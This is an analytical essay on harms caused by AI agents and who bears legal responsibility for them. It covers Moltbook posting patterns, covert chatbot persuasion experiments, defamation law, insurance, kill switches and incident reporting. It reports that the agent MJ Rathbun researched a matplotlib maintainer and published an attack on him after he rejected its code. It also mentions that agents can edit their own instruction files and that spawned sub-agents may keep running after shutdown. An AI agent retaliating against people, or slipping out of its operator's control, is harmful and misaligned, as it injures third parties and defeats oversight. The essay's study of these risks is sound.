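Li used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents were acting on their own. An OpenClaw agent wakes on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, whereas its owner can prompt it at any time. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average but scores about 1.3.

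Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (scores above 1). The rest were unclear. None of the six viral stories Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, often within a second of each other.

Timing is fairly weak evidence about any single post, because an agent that posts on a regular schedule may still be promoting what its owner told it to. Li's best check came from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of all agents. This suggests that irregular agents had attentive owners, but not that the owners wrote the posts.

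The agents also conversed less than the headlines implied. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted about 185,000 agents that had posted or commented by early October, roughly 12% of those registered, and found that activity had slowly declined after the initial burst. So when a story seems to have no human author, an investigator should look for one before concluding that the agents made it up.

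### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

An agent called MJ Rathbun is a harder case, because it may well have acted without a direct order. In February 2026 it offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. The task carried the label "Good first issue", which software projects use for newcomers (Willison, 2026). Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, rejected the change. The agent then researched him and published a 1,100-word post attacking him by name. It accused him of "gatekeeping", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

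Shambaugh investigated the case himself and published his findings in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog. The agent was publicly active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. Its operator later came forward anonymously, called the project a "social experiment", and denied ordering the post or reading it in advance. The operator had told the agent to run a blog, and when it asked about other people's comments, usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

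The agent's personality came from a text file, which contained lines such as "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The operator did not know when those two lines had appeared. The agent could edit the file and had spent time on Moltbook early on, so other agents' posts may have influenced what it wrote in the file. If so, agents whose owners had never heard of Shambaugh were part of the cause.

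Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without being told to, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent at all. His estimates rely partly on the account of the anonymous operator, who has a reason to play down their own role. But the operator's responsibility does not depend much on which explanation is right. Even if the agent wrote the post without being told to, the operator gave it a public blog, told it not to ask before replying to people, and kept it running for six days after the attack.

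The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. It withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. As The Shamblog points out, readers knew whom to blame, and Ars Technica had a reputation to protect. The operator of MJ Rathbun is anonymous and has no reputation to lose.

### How groups of agents settle on one answer

Moltbook reveals little about what agents do without people, but researchers have studied groups of agents in simple games. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a list. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees only its own last five games and is not told that it belongs to a group. Yet with three of the four models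 tested, groups of 24 agents choosing from ten names each settled on a single name by about round 15.

The groups also developed preferences that their members did not start with. When agents based on Llama 3.1 could choose only between the names Q and M, they first picked M 50.8% of the time, which is close to chance. But an agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, while an agent that had failed in the opposite order went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. This difference led to more matches on M, which made M still more popular. A developer who tested agents one at a time, before they had any history, would have missed this bias.

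Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always gave the other name. Depending on the model and the name, these stubborn agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group to convert everyone else. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) repeated the test with other models. Two models switched when 20% of the group was stubborn, five needed 30% or more, and two never switched. In a comparable experiment with people, 25% was enough.

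The number of agents needed to change a group's convention also depends on their positions in the network. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents on a network where a few had far more contacts than the rest. The median share of stubborn agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% if they held the best-connected positions, 16% if they were scattered at random and 35% if they held the least-connected positions. Someone who wanted to change the convention would therefore need about 300 well-connected agents or 1,600 randomly placed ones.

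These percentages do not apply directly to rumours. The game rewards agreement and no name is more correct than another, whereas an agent that reads about a bankruptcy can check it in a register. Passaro and colleagues also used recorded choices from older models such as GPT-4o. Their result is still a good reason for a platform to watch its most-read accounts most closely.

### How far agents change people's minds

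The best evidence on whether any of this affects people comes from politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment that gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, some of the chatbots began arguing against their users' views on universal basic income, but only when the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

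| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly income | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for that support | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

The effect on support was too small to distinguish from zero. The main difficulty was getting basic income into the conversation. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had heard the chatbot mention it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, the share reached only 60%. If the whole effect came from those people, it would be an average of about 0.057 standard deviations each, less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation.

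Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence of mass AI persuasion in the real world, although AI now beats champion debaters in experiments. Fears that chatbots will quietly swing elections therefore look exaggerated for now.

This is less reassuring for a victim like Shambaugh or the supplier. A buyer who searches for "supplier 4471" has already raised the subject, so an agent doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring it up. She probably has no opinion of the supplier yet, either. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in experiments for *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that chatbots told to promote a conspiracy theory substantially raised belief in it among people who had been unsure. And if the retailer's buying agent reads the forum, the supplier can lose its account without any person changing their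 mind.

### Suing the operator

A defamation victim generally has to show that the defendant made a false statement of fact about her to someone else. In the United States she must also prove fault, which for a private person usually means at least carelessness. MJ Rathbun's operator looks careless, but much of the post was opinion, and it is hard to prove that "gatekeeping" is false. Shambaugh would also have to find out whom to sue. Courts can order companies to identify an anonymous user, but US courts usually want evidence of a genuine claim first, because the Constitution protects anonymous speech. The operator had switched between several companies' models so that no single company saw everything the agent was doing.

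Naming all four owners would not solve the supplier's problem. A's owner published only a question. Repeating a defamatory claim normally counts as making it, but Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects providers and users of online services from liability for information that someone else provided. The owner of an agent that copies a post word for word may therefore be protected, but the owner of an agent that adds a new claim, as C and D did, probably isn't.

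D's owner is the best defendant, since D's post was the first to state the falsehood as a fact. But the owner can reply that D relied on three posts and that nobody told it to write about this supplier. The user in Mukherjee and Chang's copyright example has much the same excuse. The supplier's stronger argument is that the owner was careless to let an agent announce bankruptcies without checking the register.

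### When the company's own system speaks

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, have produced a damaging claim that no person wrote. In January 2026, a search for a German publisher and the German word for "scam", which Google's search box suggested, returned a summary that began by confirming the suspicion. According to the summary, the publisher lured customers into subscription traps and often changed its name. The summary also associated the publisher with a dubious business, but none of the linked pages made that connection.

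On 28 May, the regional court LG München I (2026) ordered Google not to repeat most of these claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 per violation. The court rejected Google's argument that it was only displaying other people's information and that users could check the links. It held that the summary was Google's own statement, because Google's system had chosen the words, the structure and the connection between the companies, and only Google could influence that system.

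The judges also saw a gap in protection, because the publisher could not have sued the linked websites, which had never made the claim. The CJEU had a similar worry in the SCHUFA ruling, where a woman would otherwise have had nobody to explain her credit score. Both courts assigned responsibility to whoever produced the new statement. The same approach would make D's owner answer for D's post.

The ruling has limits, though, and Security Management reports that Google plans to appeal. The order stops Google from repeating the claims but awards the publisher no money. The court did not need to find Google at fault to issue it, whereas a claim for damages would normally require fault. And if 40 companies' shopping assistants read D's post and each wrote its own summary, the supplier might need 40 orders.

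US law is unsettled on whether Section 230 covers such summaries. Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that it should not, because the company's AI rewrites other people's words much as a newspaper does. He estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of 10% and five trillion searches a year. The real number must be lower, since not every search produces a summary, but it could still include many false accusations. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because a summary wrongly identified him as a sex offender.

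### What the platform owes

Section 230 also protects a forum in the United States from most claims over what its users' agents post. In the EU, the Digital Services Act exempts a site from liability for other people's posts until it knows that a post is illegal, and the site must then act quickly to keep the exemption. Sites must offer a way to report illegal content, but no law may require them to monitor everything. Only platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess wider risks, such as manipulation by automated accounts, and Moltbook is almost certainly far too small for that rule to apply.

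These rules apply to one post at a time. The supplier can report D's post, and the forum may well remove it. But A's question is legal, and as long as B's and C's posts remain, another agent can combine them into the same claim an hour later.

A platform can still see which accounts belong to the same owner and coordinate their posts, which no victim can. Moltbook let one person run hundreds of agents and set no limit on how fast they could post. After it intervened, the four accounts' share of comments fell from 32.1% to 0.5%. So it would be reasonable to judge a platform by whether it had basic limits, as well as by how it handled each complaint.

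Sometimes nobody will be liable. If the four owners had sensible checks and the forum removed D's post promptly, the supplier may have no claim against any of them, but it would still need people to stop believing it is bankrupt.

### Labels, corrections and posting limits

Labelling automated accounts is the easiest measure to write into law, but it does little by itself. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that, in a survey experiment with over 1,500 Americans, messages about public policy were just as persuasive when labelled as written by AI, even though most participants believed the label. Shambaugh knew that he was dealing with an agent, but that did not tell him who was behind it. On Moltbook, the labels were often misleading because people were steering accounts that looked autonomous.

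A more useful label would show readers which accounts share an owner. If ten posts about the supplier carried the same owner code, a buyer could count them as one report, as in the calculation above. The code need not reveal the owner's name. But it would not help with agents A to D, which belong to four different companies. Those agents would have to link each post to the posts it relied on, so a reader could trace the claim back to A's question.

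Such links would also make corrections more effective, because the forum could attach a correction to every post that drew on the false one. There is some evidence that corrections work. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the rise in conspiracy beliefs. In the Munich case, newer summaries included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business. MJ Rathbun, by contrast, published an apology but left the attack online. The experiments make corrections look easier than they are, because the same people saw both the false claim and the correction. A buyer who read D's post may never return to the forum to see it corrected.

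A legal right of correction raises a free-speech problem in the United States. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. German law gives people a right of reply in newspapers. An American state could reward corrections with less legal risk than ordering them, for example by reducing damages if an agent's owner corrects a false post within two days. Many states already have similar rules for newspapers.

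Limits on posting are easier to defend because they apply regardless of a post's content. A forum could allow each owner five agents and each agent ten posts a day. With 17,000 owners, Moltbook would have had at most 85,000 agents instead of 1.5 million. The limits should apply to each owner, not to similar messages. Limiting similar messages would silence 500 tenants whose agents all complain about the same landlord. A platform can adopt such limits voluntarily, but a government that imposed them would have to show that they restricted no more speech than necessary.

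Security Management reports that the Munich court gave AI statements no free-speech protection because an algorithm produces them. That reasoning goes too far when a woman tells her agent to publish her complaint about a hospital. The agent may choose the words, but the opinion is hers, and other people have an interest in reading it. The law can protect her complaint and still hold her responsible if the agent adds a false accusation against a named doctor.

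Limits per owner also require the platform to tell owners apart. If it collects their real names to do this, it puts anonymous critics at risk. An outside identity company could instead tell the platform only whether two accounts belong to the same person.

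## Making sure someone can pay and someone can stop the agents

The supplier could win a case against the owner of agent D, which announced its bankruptcy on the forum, and still be no better off. Suppose the owner has $8,000 in savings and runs a few agents from a rented server. The court orders him to pay $300,000, but he can't, and his agents keep posting.

### An operator with little to lose

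Lawyers call someone who cannot pay a judgment in full "judgment proof". Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that people with few assets have too little reason to be careful.

Suppose an operator with $50,000 in assets runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss:

expected loss = 0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000 a year

expected cost to the operator = 0.01 × $50,000 = $500 a year

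He would run the agent for a profit of $1,000 a year, although the expected harm is a hundred times as large. He would also skip sensible precautions, such as a $5,000 test that halved the risk. The test would prevent $50,000 in expected losses, but under strict liability it would lower his own expected cost by only $250.

A fault rule gives the operator a somewhat stronger reason to test the agent. If the test counts as proper care, it frees him from all liability and saves him the full $500. Shavell therefore finds the problem less pronounced under a fault rule than under strict liability, though $500 is still far too little to make him spend $5,000.

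Joint and several liability helps the victim if another wrongdoer has money, but this operator may have acted alone. Policymakers have several other ways to make sure money is available.

| Remedy | Who bears the cost | Position for AI agents in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary insurance | Operators who choose to buy it | On sale, though some ordinary policies now exclude AI |
| Compulsory insurance | Every operator the law covers, and indirectly their customers | Proposed |
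| Deposit or stake | The agent's owner, who cannot use the money in the meantime | Proposed |
| Industry compensation fund | All contributors, including careful ones | Proposed |

### Insurance that operators choose to buy

Ignoring the insurer's own costs, a fair premium for $10 million of cover would be $100,000 a year, twice what the operator owns. He has almost no reason to buy it, because $99,500 of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on his victims. A company with $50 million in assets does have a reason, because it would have to pay for the loss itself. Voluntary insurance therefore tends to leave out the operators whose victims need it most.

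Even a company with insurance may not know whether its policy covers an agent's mistakes. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) sorts AI risks into those that policies expressly cover, those they exclude, those no private insurer could easily take on, and "silent" exposures, where the policy doesn't mention AI but the insurer might have to pay anyway. Old policies usually exclude harm the policyholder intended. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) asks whether such exclusions apply when an agent deceives someone against its developer's wishes.

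Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their coverage. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many US insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. These policies usually cover defamation as well as injury and property damage. If the sourcing firm's policy contained the broadest exclusion, the insurer could refuse to pay the supplier's defamation claim, which is one of the supplier's stronger claims.

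*Underwriting the Agent Economy* defends exclusions as a healthy correction because they can keep a line of insurance from collapsing under risks that nobody priced. They also reduce moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay. But the paper argues that insurers who only write exclusions abandon their customers.

Specialist insurance policies fill part of the gap. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses from AI errors. That year the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company published AIUC-1, a standard for agents that links an audit to insurance. Yao also lists HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, among the companies introducing AI liability products.

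A standard matters because an insurer can reward care only if it can observe that care. If the insurer can verify that the operator ran the $5,000 test, it can cut his premium by $50,000, and he will pay for the test. Otherwise, he pays the same premium whether or not he runs the test, so he may skip it. He could then be less careful than an uninsured operator, who risks $50,000 of his own money.

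Agents are in some ways easier to observe than people because they leave logs. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating the losses an insurance contract has to cover from an agent's recorded behaviour, the setting it works in and its customers' exposure. But a new model version can make last month's audit useless, so an insurer would need to know about every change.

Insurers also rely on their customers not all having losses at once. Suppose 1,000 companies with the same insurer use agents built on the same model, and an update makes those agents confuse businesses with similar names. If each company causes a $10 million loss, the insurer faces $10 billion in claims within days. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* forecasts that by 2030 large companies will be able to buy billions of dollars of cover for agents, with several insurers each covering a layer of the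 losses. That forecast is hard to judge because no insurer has yet had to pay for a failure on that scale.

### Making operators insure or contribute

A law could require people who run certain agents to carry insurance, as many countries do with cars. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that a mandate brings expected losses forward and spreads them over time, so the operator pays a yearly premium instead of facing one enormous bill he can't pay. The paper cites strong evidence from environmental liabilities that companies behave differently when they lack the money to pay a court judgment, and some evidence that compulsory insurance improves matters.

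With the test, the operator would pay about $55,000 a year, with $50,000 going to the insurance premium and $5,000 to the test. If the agent earns $30,000 a year, he will switch it off, which is the right result. If it earns $80,000, it is worth running, but he has only $50,000 and may be unable to pay in advance.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that requiring minimum assets or insurance can exclude people whose activity does more good than harm. The best requirement may therefore be for less than full cover. Monthly premiums would also help an operator whose agent earns money steadily.

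Lawmakers would have to decide which agents need insurance. Requiring it for an agent that sorts one person's email seems excessive, but it is reasonable for one that can end large contracts. Proof of insurance could be part of an agent's credentials, so other companies' systems could reject uninsured agents. This would work even against a foreign operator who ignores the law, if the operator wants to do business with companies that check.

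The law or a marketplace can protect victims without an insurer by requiring each agent's owner to deposit money that victims can claim. A deposit large enough to cover a worst-case loss of $10 million would exclude almost everyone, while a $50,000 deposit would cover only 0.5% of that loss. Deposits work better for small, frequent losses. For example, a marketplace could hold $500 for each shopping agent and use it to refund wrong purchases. The owner would give up $25 a year in interest at a 5% rate.

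Deposits can work better than insurance when nobody can check how careful the owner is, because they keep the owner's own money at risk.

Some proposals would hold the money on a blockchain. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* cites work by Hu and Chen on decentralised stakes for agents. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) describes smart contracts, programs that hold money and release it when certain conditions are met. A smart contract can release payment on receiving cryptographic proof that an agent completed a computation, but it cannot verify that a supplier was really bankrupt, so somebody would still have to decide that dispute.

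Xu would also let agents offer their reputation, a score based on past work, as collateral. The risk of losing it might discourage an owner who needs the agent's good name, but the loss wouldn't give the supplier any money. In Xu's system anyone can create a new identity by generating a new pair of keys, so an owner might also abandon the damaged identity and start again.

An industry fund could pay victims when the operator can't be identified or has no money. Shavell gives the example of New Jersey, where insurers contribute to a fund for people injured in car accidents. According to Yao, proposals for funds and insurance would rely less on deciding how much each party is at fault, especially when it is hard to establish what caused the harm.

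This simpler arrangement gives operators less reason to be careful. Suppose 2,000 operators each have a 1% chance per year of causing a $10 million loss. The fund would cover an average of 20 losses a year and need $200 million, or $100,000 from each operator. If one operator pays for the $5,000 test, the fund's expected payments fall by $50,000, but his own contribution falls by only $25. The fund could charge him less for testing his agent, but it would then need much the same information as an insurer.

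The best combination seems to be compulsory insurance for the most dangerous agents and a smaller fund for victims of uninsured or unidentified ones. Insurers would have a reason to check how the agents work. Neither the insurance nor the fund would help if the law still refused to compensate purely financial losses, because an insurer only pays what its customer owes.

### Should the agent itself be liable?

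The law could treat the agent as a legal person with its own money, instead of finding an owner who can pay. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they caused. In the same resolution, Parliament suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

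The supplier would benefit from having a single defendant and a fund to claim from, without having to work out whether the developer, the deployer or the user had been careless. Maritime law already allows something similar. A claimant can sue a ship, and a court can seize and sell it even if the owner is abroad and hard to find.

Xu wants agents to have more independence than that, arguing that they can't take a full part in the economy while a human holds their bank account and legal identity. Xu proposes that they own assets and make agreements as "economic peers". Most of the case for liability doesn't depend on that equality, though. Someone can support a separate fund for each agent without thinking the agent deserves any rights.

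The main objection to holding agents themselves liable is that owners could use them to avoid liability. The owner of agent D could give it $1,000, keep the profits himself and leave his victims to sue the agent, deliberately creating a defendant with too little money to pay a judgment. A shipowner who loses a ship loses something valuable and hard to replace, but D's owner could set up another copy of the agent that afternoon.

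The law could prevent this by requiring each agent to have a large enough fund. But the money would protect victims just as well if it belonged to the owner, and then the agent would not need to be a legal person.

Agents are also hard to punish. Xu accepts that nobody can shame an agent into compliance, imprison it or fine it in any meaningful way. Supporters of personhood can reply that nobody can imprison a company either, but a company has directors who fear for their money and careers, and courts can sometimes make its owners pay its debts. Fining an agent would influence somebody's behaviour only if a person cared about the agent's money.

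In 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against electronic personhood. The European Parliament changed its position in October 2020, saying that AI systems did not need legal personality. On 30 October 2026 Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or personhood risked obscuring human responsibility, according to *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (Catholic World News, 2026).

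The objections seem stronger for now, mainly because insurance and deposits can provide the same money without giving owners a new way to escape liability. Under current US law, as PYMNTS reports, an AI system cannot own property or bear liability, so courts have to find a person or company behind it.

### Who can stop agents at several companies

Compensation doesn't prevent the next mistake. While the supplier's lawyers argue about $300,000, credit-agent-12 may be telling other customers that the supplier is bankrupt. Several parties might be able to stop the agent.

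| Who wants to stop the agent | What they can do | Does the power exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Its deployer | Switch it off or cancel its permissions | Yes |
| A business partner | Refuse its messages, and demand a shutdown if a contract allows it | Yes, but the second power needs a contract |
| The company that supplies the model | Cut off the customer's access | Usually, under its terms of service |
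| A court | Order a company or person to stop using the agent | Yes, but orders take time and may have no effect abroad |
| A national government | Use emergency powers to shut down a dangerous system | British peers proposed this in September 2026 |

The supplier of the model can act quickly to stop an agent, but it may have to switch off everything the customer runs. The agent may also use models from other suppliers. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh used several companies' models, so no single company could have been sure of stopping it.

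A shutdown also has to reach any sub-agents the agent has started. Suppose the buying agent has started three, and each of these has started three more. Switching off the buying agent leaves 12 running. The retailer could send each of them a stop command, but it would miss any that were not on its list or that ran at a company it couldn't reach.

Short-lived permissions are safer than stop commands. If each of the 12 helpers had to renew its permission every ten minutes, they could make at most 60 more decisions in total after the retailer stopped renewing, at 30 an hour each. The helpers should request renewal directly from the retailer, because a faulty parent agent might keep renewing their permissions.

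Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim guidance on AI agents in August 2026. It recommends a kill switch and a separate identity for each agent, and warns companies not to rely on the safety features built into a model (Heaton, 2026, *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*). It also calls for tight access controls and sandboxing, or confining an agent to an isolated environment (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). The guidance is not legally binding, and the NCSC plans to replace it with a formal version.

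Stopping an agent can also do harm. If a hospital's agent orders oxygen, switching it off without a replacement could be worse than leaving a minor fault until morning. The hospital needs staff who can place the orders themselves, and they should practise taking over before an emergency. An attacker could also use a command that stops agents at many companies, so each company should check who sent it.

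*An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the British peers want a much broader power, which would let the government shut down dangerous AI systems in an emergency. The article also presents the criticism that British firms need to rely less on foreign technology. If the government switched off a foreign model, it might find that its own hospitals and water companies depended on it.

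### Undoing a completed transaction

The agents may have already signed contracts and sent payments by the time someone stops them. These are easier to reverse if the company has planned a way to undo each action and left the actions that are hardest to undo until last.

| What the agents did | How to undo it | What may be left over |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended the supplier's orders | Start the orders again | A few days' lost sales |
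| Signed a contract with a rival supplier | Agree on a cancellation with the rival | Compensation for the rival, which did nothing wrong |
| Paid the rival by card | Refund the payment | Possible fees |
| Paid in cryptocurrency | Ask the recipient to send it back | The whole amount, if the recipient refuses |
| Told 25 companies that the supplier was bankrupt | Send each of them a correction | Decisions those companies have already made |

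Card networks can already reverse payments through chargebacks, and stock exchanges can cancel trades at absurd prices. Since October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims who were tricked into sending money, up to £85,000, with the sender's firm and the recipient's firm each paying half. That scheme covers fraud, so it would not help a company whose own agent simply made a bad payment. There is no general right to reverse a deal because an AI agent made it, and such a right would make selling to agents risky.

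Even after the retailer restores the supplier's account, the supplier could lose many others because of the credit-data firm's false rating. The credit-data firm should therefore keep a list of everyone who received each rating, send them all a signed correction and ask them to pass it on. If the sourcing firm has sent the rating to 60 retailers, a correction sent only to the sourcing firm would leave all of them with the false rating.

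### Reporting incidents, and the UK's plans

Other companies can look for the same fault only if they hear about it. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents, but neither is aimed at commercial harm such as a lost supply contract. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The AI Act's deadlines cover high-risk systems, but its rules for those systems have been postponed and do not apply yet.

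The UK government wants to add rules on AI to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. On 12 October, Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that the government was considering how to identify and report near misses (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Narayan also said officials were drawing up plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm. The government would need to establish what had gone wrong, contain it and support the people affected.

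A week later the government proposed an amendment to help it understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent repeats. It would set out the details in secondary legislation after consulting industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the new clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This worry is fair because a broad power can outlast the emergency that justified it. But a law limited to British companies would miss many of the models that British services use. Parliament could limit the power to systems that essential services depend on and require ministers to give reasons for each inspection.

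The bill was still not law at the end of November. The Commons debated the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) describes how reporting would work:

1. Within 24 hours of learning about a serious incident, a regulated organisation sends its regulator and the NCSC a first notice that identifies the organisation, the service and the incident.
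2. Within 72 hours, it sends a fuller report on what happened and the likely effects.
3. Digital service providers, managed service providers and data centre operators then have to identify the customers who were probably harmed, tell them and keep them informed.

The duty would also cover serious security breaches that have not yet disrupted a service. That is close to near-miss reporting, but an agent can make a dangerous mistake without anyone breaching its security.

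Warnings also have to be believable. Business Quarter cites a survey of 1,000 UK adults, commissioned by the email company Exclaimer, in which 46% had doubted whether a message they received was genuine. Agents that act on warnings automatically could be easier to fool than people. A false notice might persuade a hospital's agent to cut off a sound supplier, so an agent should verify the sender through a channel the two organisations agreed on beforehand.

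Dropping the $300,000 supplier would almost certainly not count as an incident under the bill, because a retailer's purchasing is not an essential service and nobody attacked a computer. But suppose a hospital buys credit reports from the same data firm, and its oxygen supplier also shares a name with a bankrupt company. A report that the retailer had lost a sound supplier this way would warn the hospital that it could lose its own. Until a law requires such incident reports, the hospital could ask for them in its contract with the data firm, including notice within 24 hours whenever credit-agent-12 matches the wrong company.
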